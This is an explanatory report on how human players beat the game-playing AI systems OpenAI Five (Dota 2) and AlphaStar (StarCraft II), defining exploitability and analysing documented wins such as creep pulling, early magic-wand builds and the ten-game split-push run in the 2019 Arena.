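# How human players found exploits in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

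## What are OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and what counts as an exploit?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are artificial-intelligence systems that learned to play competitive video games. OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, and by that October AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players.

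Both systems also lost games to people. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which proposes a new test of game-playing programs, lists Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft as games in which humans could find strategies that consistently exploit agents with impressive win rates. How far this strong claim holds depends on who won, how often and by what means. It also depends on what counts as an exploit, since any strong player sometimes loses to bad luck or a stronger player.

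### Dota 2 and OpenAI Five

Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five players compete on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a single hero, a character with its own abilities. Each base contains a large building called the Ancient, and the team that destroys the other side's Ancient wins. Killing enemy heroes helps a team do this but doesn't win the game by itself, so a team can lose most of the fights and still win.

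Three paths called lanes connect the two bases, and towers along them shoot at nearby enemies. Both bases keep sending out creeps, computer-controlled soldiers that march along the lanes towards the enemy base and attack the units and buildings in their way. Heroes earn gold by striking the killing blow on a creep, killing enemy heroes and destroying buildings. They spend it on items, which a small unit called a courier can carry to them on the map. They also gain experience, which unlocks and strengthens their abilities. A hero who dies loses some gold and returns to the base after a delay. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and advantages tend to grow because richer heroes win fights more easily and so earn more gold.

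With five heroes and three lanes, a team must constantly choose between grouping up and spreading out. Five heroes together will usually beat two or three, but they can defend only one place at a time. A team that split-pushes takes advantage of this by attacking buildings in separate lanes and avoiding full team fights. When the defenders arrive in force in one lane, the attackers there have already left, and their teammates are destroying a tower in another.

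Each team sees only the area near its own units and buildings, and the "fog of war" hides the rest of the map. A hidden hero may be collecting gold, approaching an undefended tower or waiting in ambush. Some items and power-ups make a hero invisible even at close range.

OpenAI Five is a neural network with about 159 million parameters. Five copies of it play as a team, each controlling one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a single training run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. The network learned by self-play, playing against current and past copies of itself. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none.

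OpenAI Five played a slightly reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes then available and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought items and steered the courier. Five days after the match against OG, OpenAI opened the system to the public for a long weekend under the name OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI (2019) said the purpose was to find out how far the system was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". The rest of this report distinguishes between these two ways of losing.

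### StarCraft II and AlphaStar

Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft II in 2010, and it is usually played one-on-one. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, break winning down into four tasks: gather resources, construct production buildings, build an army and destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Each player picks one of three races. The Terrans are humans with versatile machinery, the Zerg are a swarm of fast-breeding beasts, and the Protoss are an advanced species with few but powerful warriors. The races share no units or buildings, so a plan that works against one may be useless against another, and professionals tend to specialise in one.

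In StarCraft II, units called workers gather minerals and gas. Nebu, in *Game Guide*, a set of instructions from Blizzard, recommends between 22 and 30 workers per base, after which more workers bring in little. A player who wants a larger income has to build an expansion, a second or third base beside a fresh mineral field. Expansions use resources that could have gone into soldiers, and they give the enemy more to attack. Much of the game's strategy is deciding how much to risk on expanding at a given moment. A raid on the workers can hurt as much as a lost battle because it reduces the income needed for the next army, so players often fly a few units behind enemy lines to attack them.

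How greedy a player can safely be depends on what the opponent is doing, which the game hides. Nebu explains in a companion guide that players can still see the terrain in areas they have explored but no longer watch, but not enemy movements or new buildings there. Players therefore have to scout, which means sending a unit to look. Liquipedia's *Scouting*, an entry in a player-maintained encyclopedia, says that almost any planned opening calls for some scouting in the first three to eight minutes. One reason is the cannon rush, an early attack in which a Protoss player secretly builds defensive towers in or beside the opponent's base. Defenders can usually stop it if they see the first tower going up, but they may lose within minutes if they look too late.

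Some units can cloak or burrow underground, and while they are hidden, ordinary soldiers cannot target them even when they are in view. Blizzard's *Game Guide* lists the detectors that reveal them, such as missile turrets for the Terrans, observers and photon cannons for the Protoss, and overseers for the Zerg. A player without detectors may lose an army to units it cannot attack, so good players build detectors before the threat appears, based on what they have scouted or guessed.

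AlphaStar is the name of several agents. In December 2018, a preliminary version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. That version played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, and could see every visible part of the map at once. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the later version, which played all three races, viewed the game through a movable camera as people do, and had a capped action rate. It played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, and reached Grandmaster, the highest league.

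Battle.net ranks players by matchmaking rating, or MMR, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. Dota 2 uses a rating with the same name on a different scale. OpenAI put 5,000 MMR at about the 95th percentile of Dota 2 players, whereas the later version of AlphaStar reached 5,835 with Zerg, its weakest race, and ranked above 99.7% of ranked StarCraft II players.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games from recorded replays. The next stage of its training is the main difference from OpenAI Five. An agent that trains only against itself can keep beating its previous version without ever becoming better than the first. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If the current agent favours rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock.

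Practice against older copies makes such forgetting less likely, and OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games that way. DeepMind found that playing against a mixture of all past copies was not enough for StarCraft II, so it used league training, in which agents with different roles play one another. Main agents try to beat all the others, while exploiters look for weaknesses in other agents and need not be strong overall. The league was meant to expose weaknesses during training that human opponents would otherwise find afterwards.

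### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Berner and colleagues define it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions, and AlphaStar's policy has the same form. In both systems, the policy is a neural network. The network keeps a memory during a game, so it can react to what the opponent did five minutes earlier, but it does not learn from losing to a person. OpenAI Five trained on games against itself and AlphaStar on games inside its league, so a person who beat either one with a trick could try it again on the same policy, whereas a human opponent would probably have prepared for it.

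The best response to a fixed policy is the strategy that scores highest against it. That strategy may do poorly against other opponents, since it only has to beat this one.

Exploitability turns this into a number. Take a game with two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss (for Dota 2, count each team as one player). Such a game has a value, the average payoff that a player obtains when both sides play perfectly. Write π for the policy under study, u(σ, π) for the average payoff to an opponent who plays strategy σ against it, and v for the value of the game to that opponent. Then

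exploitability of π = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

A policy's exploitability is the amount a best-responding opponent earns against it beyond what that opponent could earn against perfect play. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it this way. Some other papers average this amount over both player positions, which gives the same result when the game is symmetric and the policy plays both positions alike.

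Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A win scores one point, a draw zero and a loss minus one. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is zero, and perfect play means choosing each option a third of the time. A player who slightly favors rock might choose it 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each.

| Opponent's strategy | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average points |
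|---|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Always rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Always playing paper is the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1 points a game. An opponent who plays perfectly (top row) breaks even and never discovers the habit. To profit from it, the opponent has to give up perfect play and choose paper more often, which is itself an easy strategy to beat.

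The player's average result depends on the opponents. If half of them always play scissors and the other half play perfectly, this player gains 0.05 points a game and looks better than average. In a more extreme case, someone who always plays rock faces a room where 99 people always play scissors and one always plays paper. The rock player wins 99% of games against randomly chosen opponents but loses every game to the person who plays paper. A high average win rate reflects the opponents faced so far and the strategies they used, and it doesn't limit how badly the player can do against a strategy that few of them tried.

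*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which describes a program for the board game Diplomacy, notes that a highly exploitable program may do well against people at first and badly once they have adapted. The researchers therefore trained a second program to beat the first, and also had expert players play repeatedly against six copies of the first. AlphaStar's trial on Battle.net included neither test. Opponents did not know whom they were facing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The 99.8% figure is a good estimate of AlphaStar's strength against players unfamiliar with it.

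The gap between ordinary results and worst-case results can be large. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with a standard learning algorithm to play Leduc poker, a small version of poker for which a computer can calculate the exact best response. A near-perfect opponent won 0.72 points a game from this agent. The best response would have won about 2.4, slightly more than it would have won from a player who acted at random. The near-perfect opponent won less because it gained only from the mistakes the agent made against sound play.

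Nobody can do that calculation for Dota 2 or StarCraft II. It requires going through every possible course of the game, which Timbers and colleagues consider out of reach even for full-sized poker and Go. Match results can still give a lower bound. If the payoff is the chance of winning and the two sides start equal, the value of the game is one half, so a bot that reliably loses 80% of its games to a person has an exploitability of at least 0.3. The true figure may be higher, since there may be a better strategy that no one has tried. For the same reason, a policy may be exploitable even after a long run without defeats.

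Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard the best response is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are as exploitable as possible, even though the first is clearly the better chess player. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to learn to win. For human challengers, the rough equivalent would be how many people tried, for how long, and how many succeeded.

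### When a win counts as an exploit

Every imperfect policy has some exploitability, and a player who is simply better will bring some of it to light by playing well. A lower bound from human games therefore cannot tell a trick from superior skill. For that one needs a narrower notion. An exploit, here, is a strategy that beats a particular system repeatedly by using a specific weakness, where general skill alone would not suffice. The later sections apply three tests to the recorded wins:

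1. The win can be repeated. The same strategy keeps beating the same version of the system, preferably in the hands of more than one player.
2. The win depends on a specific weakness. One can name a kind of situation that the policy handles badly, and without that situation the advantage disappears.
3. The strategy would fail against a comparably strong human, in the sense of losing more often than it won.

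Repeated wins matter because some upsets are bound to happen when many people play. Suppose a bot loses 5% of its games against good teams through bad luck. If a hundred such teams each played it once, about five would win, even if none had discovered a weakness. The chance of a given team winning five games in a row by the same luck is about one in three million. A streak like that all but rules out luck, but it doesn't prove an exploit, because the team may simply be stronger than the others.

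The games also have to be against the same policy. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, reports that the company drew its agents for the December 2018 matches from the league without replacement, so a player who spotted a flaw in one game could not count on finding it in the next.

A specific weakness is easiest to show when the system makes the same odd mistake in game after game. Often the situation is off-distribution, meaning unlike those in the system's training, so the training gives it little guidance. A replay in which the system was slightly outplayed in every part of the game suggests a stronger opponent instead. The most convincing evidence would be a player who wins with a particular strategy and loses without it.

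To tell an exploit from better play, one can compare how a strategy does against the bot and against a strong human. Researchers who attack Go programs use a version of this test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes training an opponent that beats a superhuman program but loses to amateurs. The researchers look for this result deliberately, because an opponent that beat everyone might just be a stronger player. The comparison is harder to make in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, because hardly anyone who found a way to beat the bot then tried it on a professional under the same rules. One has to judge instead from what good players are known to do against the strategy.

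Some cases are borderline. Split-pushing and cannon rushes are legitimate strategies that also win games between people, so beating a bot with one of them is little evidence of an exploit. But a cannon rush would still count as an exploit if it won three in ten games against humans of the bot's strength and nine in ten against the bot, because most of its success against the bot would come from something the bot does and strong humans do not.

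## How did people beat OpenAI's Dota bots before the Arena?

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot, from August 2017, played a one-on-one form of the game in which both sides use the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and fight over the middle lane. A player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying the first tower. The bot learned by self-play, but it could use only the few dozen item builds (sets of items to buy) that its engineers had listed.

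OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives the results from the week of The International, the game's annual world championship. On 7 August the bot beat the professional Pajkatt 2–1. Two days later a newer version beat Artour "Arteezy" Babaev, one of the highest-rated players in the world, 10–0. Syed "Sumail" Hassan, the leading one-on-one player, lost six games to the version of 10 August and called it unbeatable. He then won two of three games against the previous day's version. OpenAI describes no trick behind those two wins, so he seems to have beaten a slightly weaker bot through ordinary play. On 11 August the bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on the main stage.

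### What the public found in 2017

OpenAI also let visitors to The International play the bot and try to beat it by any means. They played over 1,000 games, and Valve offered 50 sets of cosmetic items as prizes. htxt.co.za (2017) reports that visitors had claimed all 50 by the end of the night, and according to Dot Esports the winners were not professionals. OpenAI sorted the successful strategies into three groups: creep pulling, using a speed advantage to get an early kill, and level-one razes.

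Creep pulling works because creeps will chase an enemy hero who provokes them. The player walked past the bot's outer towers to the place where its creeps appear, and drew each new wave away from the lane. After a few minutes, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map. The player's own creeps could then reach the bot's tower unopposed and slowly wear it down, without the player having to win a fight. This is the clearest exploit of the three, because it depends on a situation that two copies of the bot would hardly ever produce in self-play, and because a strong human would probably notice the missing creeps and either hunt the player down or defend the tower.

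Other visitors bought two cheap items at the start, Orb of Venom, which slows the enemy it hits, and Wind Lace, which makes its owner faster. At level one the bot could not escape a hero with both, so the player could kill it early. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot again. OpenAI thought it could fix this by changing the training, much as it had done that week for an unfamiliar item. This suggests that the bot lost because it had little practice against such opponents, which would make the strategy an exploit too. The evidence is weaker than for creep pulling, though, because buying speed for an early kill is also a reasonable plan against a person.

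Killing the bot with razes at level one took far more skill. Shadow Fiend's main spell, Shadowraze, damages an area at a fixed distance in front of the hero, so the player has to judge both distance and direction. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 MMR killed the bot this way by landing three to five razes in quick succession. Arteezy, rated around 10,000, had lost ten games in a row to the bot, so general skill alone probably doesn't explain their success, unless they faced a weaker version. This is a borderline exploit because the players targeted a weak moment in the bot's game but had to play very well to take advantage of it.

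OpenAI published no success rate for any of these strategies. The main evidence that players could repeat them is that they recurred often enough to form groups. Some odd plans failed. The Dota personality SirActionSlacks, for instance, lost after trying to distract the bot by rushing it with a courier.

### Weaknesses that OpenAI repaired

Pajkatt won on 7 August by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains a charge when a nearby enemy casts a spell, and its owner can turn the charges into health and mana, the resource used to cast spells. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight that it would normally have won, then healed himself with the wand and other items. OpenAI found that the bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand.

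The engineers added Pajkatt's build, which included a wand, to the training list. By 10 August, Sumail had noticed that the bot was casting its razes out of the opponent's sight. A wand gains no charge from a spell that its owner doesn't see, a rule the engineers had not known. Training against the wand had apparently taught the bot to counter it within three days.

Pajkatt won only one game this way, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before anyone is known to have repeated the win. His win therefore fails the test of repetition, but it seems fair to call it a probable exploit because the weakness was specific and the fix suggests that OpenAI had identified it correctly.

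Self-play also produced a different weakness, without any human involved. On 9 August, a few hours before Arteezy arrived, the engineers saw that the newest version was losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. They considered going back to an older version, but then found that the rest of its play was excellent and that the early losses made it look weak, which baited copies of itself into attacking too aggressively. More self-play removed this exploit because the bot learned to counter the bait. In the meantime, the engineers used the 7 August version for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game, and finished joining them twenty minutes before the match.

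Self-play could deal with the bait because both sides of a training game could discover it. But no bot in training was allowed to buy the early wand build, so self-play could not have dealt with it until a person revealed the gap.

OpenAI also responded by making the training games more varied. In March 2017 its first agent beat other bots but became confused against humans. As OpenAI (2018) recounts, the engineers then randomised the health, speed and starting level of units during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, when a test player was consistently beating the one-on-one bot, the engineers increased the randomisation, and the player started to lose.

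It is hard to say whether that player had an exploit, because OpenAI doesn't describe the winning strategy and the bot was improving in other ways during those months. Still, the order of events suggests that narrow training was at least part of the problem. Randomisation didn't cover everything, as the bot had trained with varied speeds and still lost to faster opponents at The International.

OpenAI made the wand fix a routine part of training for the five-on-five system. According to Berner and colleagues, the training games randomly removed items from each hero's standard build and added others that people usually buy for that hero. The system could therefore encounter many unusual builds before a human tried them.

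### The five-on-five record

Five-on-five Dota allows far more unusual strategies than one-on-one, and OpenAI wrote in 2017 that tricks like the ones its visitors used would not count as exploits there. A system for the full game would have to handle situations it had never seen. The matches below, from August 2018 onwards, are the ones Berner and colleagues list against strong human teams.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five | Length of lost games |
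|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 35:47 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 48:46, 38:55 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | 52:29 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese veterans | 0–1 | 45:44 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | |

All five losses came within three weeks and lasted more than 35 minutes each, while the three games the system won that August each took less than 25. Berner and colleagues connect results of this sort to an early style of play, in which the system played for large group fights instead of gathering resources for later. It won quickly if it got ahead early, but if the other team avoided those fights, it fell behind and could not recover.

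Avoiding fights against such a team is also sound play against people, so the weakness looks more like poor long-term strategy than like the 2017 bot's confusion over creeps. Still, a team that knew about the weakness could prepare to exploit it.

Team Secret may have beaten the bots by finding an exploit. It lost the first game in 17 minutes and won the next two. In a post carried by The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the bots won the first game while Secret was adjusting to their style. But Secret was also among the best teams in the world, so it could have won without an exploit. Brockman added that the bots had lost to several non-professional teams the week before The International. Superior skill is a less likely explanation for those losses, but he didn't say how the teams won, so it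 is unclear whether they had found an exploit.

### The line-up chosen by the audience

OpenAI Five lost a game on 5 August 2018 because OpenAI let the live audience and online viewers choose the system's heroes. It was the third game at an event called the Benchmark, where the system played five people from the top 0.05% of players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI Five had won the first two games.

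Teams normally take turns picking heroes in a draft, which matters because some abilities combine well and others leave a team with obvious gaps. OpenAI Five's network had an output that estimated its chance of winning, and the engineers used this output for drafting (OpenAI, 2018). They built an artificial opening frame for each of the 11 million possible match-ups, recorded the network's estimate for each, and searched for the best pick at every turn. Its estimated chance of winning was 95% after the first draft and 76.2% after the second.

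GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* reports that the audience deliberately gave the bots a greedy line-up of only "cores", heroes who need a lot of gold before they become powerful, and no supporting heroes. Before the game, the network estimated that the bots had a 2.9% chance of winning. That estimate rose as high as 17% during play, but the bots lost after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

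The audience's choice of heroes handicapped the system before the game began. The network learned its estimates from games in which copies of itself played both sides, so a 2.9% chance of winning means roughly that the line-up would lose even to an equally good opponent. A human team might have done somewhat better with those heroes, since human observers had considered the first match-up about even when the network's estimate was 95%. But nothing about the game shows that the opponents found a flaw in how the system played.

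### The International 2018

On 22 August OpenAI Five played paiN Gaming, a mostly Brazilian team already out of the tournament. A third party chose the heroes for both sides. According to The Register, three of the bots wandered in circles at the start, but they recovered and began to win fights and collect more gold. The bots got more kills than paiN but lost their towers one after another, and a final battle left their Ancient undefended.

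Some of the bots' behaviour was odd. They lingered outside the lair of Roshan, a powerful monster whose killer receives an item that revives a dead hero. Waiting there gives the other team time to attack towers. The bots also cast powerful spells with few or no enemies nearby. Mike Cook, a games researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Pro gamers defeat Elon Musk's AI bots in Dota 2* (2018), judged the bots very good from moment to moment but bad at large-scale decisions.

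The next day, the bots played five Chinese veterans, most of them no longer active professionals. The bots led early by nine kills to four. The two sides were about level after 23 minutes, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018), and later the bots lost two towers while fighting Roshan. The veterans built a large lead in gold and eventually won the big fights too. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018), the bots roughly kept up on kills in both matches but seldom on gold.

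OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) points to three differences from the Benchmark. The opponents at The International were much better, OpenAI Five did not choose its own heroes, and each team shared one courier that could be killed. At the Benchmark, each hero had its own courier that could not die, and constant deliveries of healing items let the bots keep attacking without returning to base. OpenAI Five had trained with the shared courier for only six days.

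OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the system needed more training, bug fixes and fewer hand-written scripts, and did not blame the courier change. The match record supports OpenAI's view of the courier. Team Secret had won two games out of three while the bots still had their private couriers, so strong teams could beat them under the old rule too. The heroes don't fully explain the losses either. In October the system won two games against Team Lithium with the line-ups from The International, though Lithium was weaker than paiN.

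Both losses are best described as ordinary defeats. The human teams made better decisions about gold, towers and when to fight, which would also win games against people. The losses don't show one strategy beating the same policy twice, because each team played only once and the policy changed between the matches. Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register that after the first loss the engineers had reduced the rewards for things like kills and gold, hoping the bots would focus on winning.

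PC Gamer reports that both teams spent part of their games trapping bots in situations the bots had not learned to escape. This is closer to an exploit and may have been a real weakness, but PC Gamer describes it as a diversion, and neither team seems to have needed it to win.

### OG tries an unusual line-up

OpenAI Five won all ten of the listed games against professional teams between October 2018 and February 2019, before playing OG. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with heroes chosen to exploit two suspected flaws, a weakness against early ambushes and difficulty with unpredictable play. Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen took Riki, a hero who turns invisible, to the middle lane. Sébastien "Ceb" Debs, playing Viper, killed enemy creeps before they reached the front of the lane, a tactic called cutting creep waves.

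The plan had some early success. OG killed several of the bots' heroes about five minutes in, and the network's estimate of its chances of winning dropped. After 18 minutes OG led by 19 kills to 16, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*. Around then, OpenAI Five killed three heroes in a row, gathered its team in the middle lane and announced a 95% chance of victory. It won after 38 minutes. OG lost the second game in less than 21 minutes, and WIN.gg saw no untested tactics to blame for that loss.

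OG's attempt to exploit the bots by picking Riki surprised spectators, but OpenAI Five had trained with the hero. Riki was already in OpenAI's pool at the Benchmark, and every training game drew ten heroes at random from the pool. With 17 heroes in the final pool, Riki would have appeared in more than half of the games. Berner and colleagues found that the drafting program rated Riki as the best pick available to OG at that point, although people play the hero very differently from OpenAI Five. If anything was unfamiliar to the policy, it was how OG played Riki, and OG still lost the game.

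OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein remained convinced that the flaws were real. "We just had to split them up and exploit their flaws," he said after the match. He thought that the bots handled vision (what each team can see) badly. In an interview quoted by the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan, he expected OG to take at least one game out of five, and to win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. OG played only two games, far too few to test those predictions, but the public had many more attempts in the Arena.

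## What happened in the OpenAI Five Arena?

The Arena opened at 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, 18 April 2019, and closed just before midnight on Sunday, about 78 hours later. Anyone with an account on Steam, the online store that distributes Dota 2, could log in and request a server. In competitive mode, five people played against the five bots, and a public leaderboard showed the results. Many more games (35,466) took place in a cooperative mode, where people and bots shared a team. Only the competitive games tested whether people could beat the system.

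OpenAI had known that its one-on-one bot would lose to clever strategies, but it did not know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues accept that beating the champions, OG, in a single two-game match showed great skill but did not show that the system could handle everything the wider community might try. They ran the Arena to see whether "creative or out-of-distribution play" could beat it consistently.

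Both sides chose from the same 17 heroes as in the OG match, and the same items were missing. The policy stayed fixed throughout and learned nothing from the Arena games. In a Reddit question-and-answer session during the event, nadipity, a member of OpenAI's team, relayed the researcher David Farhi's explanation that the team had exported a frozen copy of the network a few days earlier. Self-play training had continued in the background, but a newer copy would have been too little better to justify the technical risk of swapping it in. Farhi added that human games would hardly have affected the training, because the whole Arena had so far produced less play than about one minute of self-play.

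The bots were locked during the Arena, so a team that found a weakness on Friday could use it again on Sunday against the same policy. This makes the Arena a much better test for exploits than any of the earlier matches. Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, wrongly reported that the bots were continually learning during the event, though a player quoted in the same article correctly said that the bots were locked and the humans were learning.

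Opinions differed beforehand on whether anyone would find an exploit. Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to work out a "cheese", gamers' word for a strategy that relies on a trick, and thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. In the writer gwern's Reddit thread about the OG match, one commenter said split-pushing was the usual answer to the bots' style of grouping up and attacking early, but thought the heroes who make it possible were not among the 17 available.

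### What the 99.4% counts

OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 teams. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Berner and colleagues count these as wins because people often quit when they were losing, and some left right after an unfavourable draft, before play began. They add that a small number of teams probably left for technical or personal reasons.

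| Games counted | Won by OpenAI Five | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 7,215 | 42 | 99.4% |
| Without abandoned games | 4,075 | 42 | 99.0% |

Humans won one game in 173 by the first count and one in 98 by the second, although the two percentages look almost the same. The first count is probably closer to what would have happened if everyone had played to the end, since most of the teams that quit were losing. The second is more useful for judging whether the system was exploitable, because a team that leaves after the draft has not tried anything against the bots. More than four games in ten ended with a team leaving after the draft or giving up later. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combines the 4,075 wins from the second count with the 99.4% from the first.

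Some news sites also confused games with teams. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says the bots beat 7,215 human teams and lost to 42, but both figures are numbers of games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says the bot defeated 99.4% of challengers, but that is the share of games it won. Berner and colleagues report that 0.9% of the teams won at least once.

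Even 29 may overstate how many separate groups found a way to win. Player.One, a gaming news site, counts 22 winning teams. GamesBeat reports that 115 people won a competitive game, but 29 full teams with no members in common would have had 145. Engadget reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. If 29 teams had won, those four would have 19 wins and the other 25 at least one each, making at least 44, which is more games than OpenAI Five lost. The numbers do fit with 22 teams. Perhaps Berner and colleagues counted a group that swapped one member as a new team, but it was not counted as one in the press figures.

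### Who won

The winners were very good at Dota. According to GamesBeat, their average rating was 6,500 MMR, and 63% held the game's highest rank, Immortal. WIN.gg reports that 15,019 people played in competitive mode, so fewer than one in a hundred was ever on a winning team. Irpan was right that a large crowd would find something, but the ratings suggest that skill also mattered a great deal.

The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. The news site ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes with 34 kills to the bots' 24. It mentions allegations that the human players cheated but doesn't say how, and it reports no finding either way. If the win was honest, it looks like an ordinary one, since Alpha Red got more kills than the bots in a game of normal length. A single win cannot show that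 the team had found a repeatable weakness.

After 1,000 games, only three human teams had won. Human wins may have become more common as players learned about the bots, but the evidence for this is weak. If humans had won at the same average rate all weekend, the chance of no human win in the first 459 games would still have been about 7%.

Player.One reports that the shortest of the 42 human wins took 26 minutes and 32 seconds and the longest an hour and 11 minutes, so nobody had a trick that beat the bots in the opening minutes. It also reports that the bots made 68 kills in one game they apparently lost, which shows how little kills can matter. Humans won 27 times from the Radiant side of the map and 15 times from the Dire side. Radiant has a built-in advantage, since OpenAI's engineers found that it won about 55% of self-play games between identical line-ups. Radiant accounted for 64%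 of the human wins, but with only 42 games the difference could easily be chance.

The wins were very unevenly spread. One team won ten in a row, nearly a quarter of the total. By Berner and colleagues' count, the other 28 teams that beat OpenAI Five had 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of those teams won exactly once.

GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If that figure pools all their games, they played about 175 and lost about 133. Without the ten-win team, the rate falls to roughly 20%. Even this slightly overstates how good these teams were, because it only includes teams that won at least once. A team that won its first game by luck and then stopped would count as having won 100%.

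Still, these teams did far better than the rest, as expected of highly rated players. Most of them seem to have been good enough to beat the bots occasionally. A few runs of three wins would not be surprising, since a team with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win any given three in a row about once in 64 tries. The ten-game run is much more surprising, because a team that won 24% of its games would win any given ten in a row less than once in a million tries.

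### How players searched for weaknesses

Players worked together to find ways to exploit the bots, using dedicated Reddit threads and Discord servers (group chat rooms), according to ONE Esports. WIN.gg reported that teams kept repeating whatever had worked, since everyone was facing the same version of the bots.

Players raised several weaknesses they had noticed in the bots during OpenAI's question-and-answer session. One asked about split-pushing as a known weakness. Another, who had been watching the games that humans won, thought the bots reacted only to what they could see. Human players would set a trap for an enemy hero who kept pushing the top lane, but the bots apparently did not. Others mentioned the bots' trouble with invisibility and with wards, items that a player places on the map to see the area around them. The bots would sometimes put four wards on the same spot. Przemysław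 Dębiak of OpenAI agreed that warding was one of the things the system had learned much less well than expected.

The players had also spotted that the bots would walk into Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone standing in an area, and leave only once they started losing health. Similarly, the bots reacted to Fissure, a spell that creates a ridge of rock, only when it blocked their way. Susan Zhang, another member of the OpenAI team, confirmed that the network did not receive all the information a human player would have.

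Most of these discoveries would not win a game. A hero who stands in Shrapnel for a second loses some health, and a team with badly placed wards sees less of the map, but OpenAI Five had beaten professional teams despite such faults. Split-pushing and invisibility were more promising because they let players reach the buildings without first beating the bots in a fight.

### The team that won ten in a row

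According to Player.One, a player called "ainodehna" led the team that won ten games in a row. *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019), a set of university slides that lists OpenAI's results page as a source, also gives ten losses to a single team. Neither Player.One nor ONE Esports lists the team's heroes, but ONE Esports describes how the team played.

The players split-pushed from the start, which kept them out of the large fights that the bots did best. They also killed the bots' creeps before these could reach the human base. A rule called backdoor protection makes a base's buildings much harder to damage unless enemy creeps are close by, so the bots could walk into the human base as a group and still make little progress. This let the humans leave their base thinly defended while they attacked. Killing the bots' creeps also cleared the way for the humans' own creeps to reach the bots' buildings.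 Visitors had used the same effect in 2017, when they drew the one-on-one bot's creeps away from its lane.

A player alone in a lane is normally an easy target for a gank, an ambush by several enemy heroes. The team countered ganks with invisibility, which the bots handled badly. A player would attack a building, turn invisible when the bots came and slip away. Invisibility may also have let the team split-push with a hero pool that the commenter in gwern's discussion had thought unsuitable for it.

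The last step was a quick attack on the Ancient. The players bought items that helped them damage buildings, and went straight for the Ancient once the towers guarding it were gone. The bots reacted too slowly to come back and defend it, so the humans could win without ever beating them in a full team fight.

OG had tried two of the same tactics five days earlier, when Topson played an invisible hero and Ceb cut the creep waves. But OG also fought the bots often enough to get 19 kills in 18 minutes. The Arena team had more chances to practise and seems to have avoided fights much more strictly.

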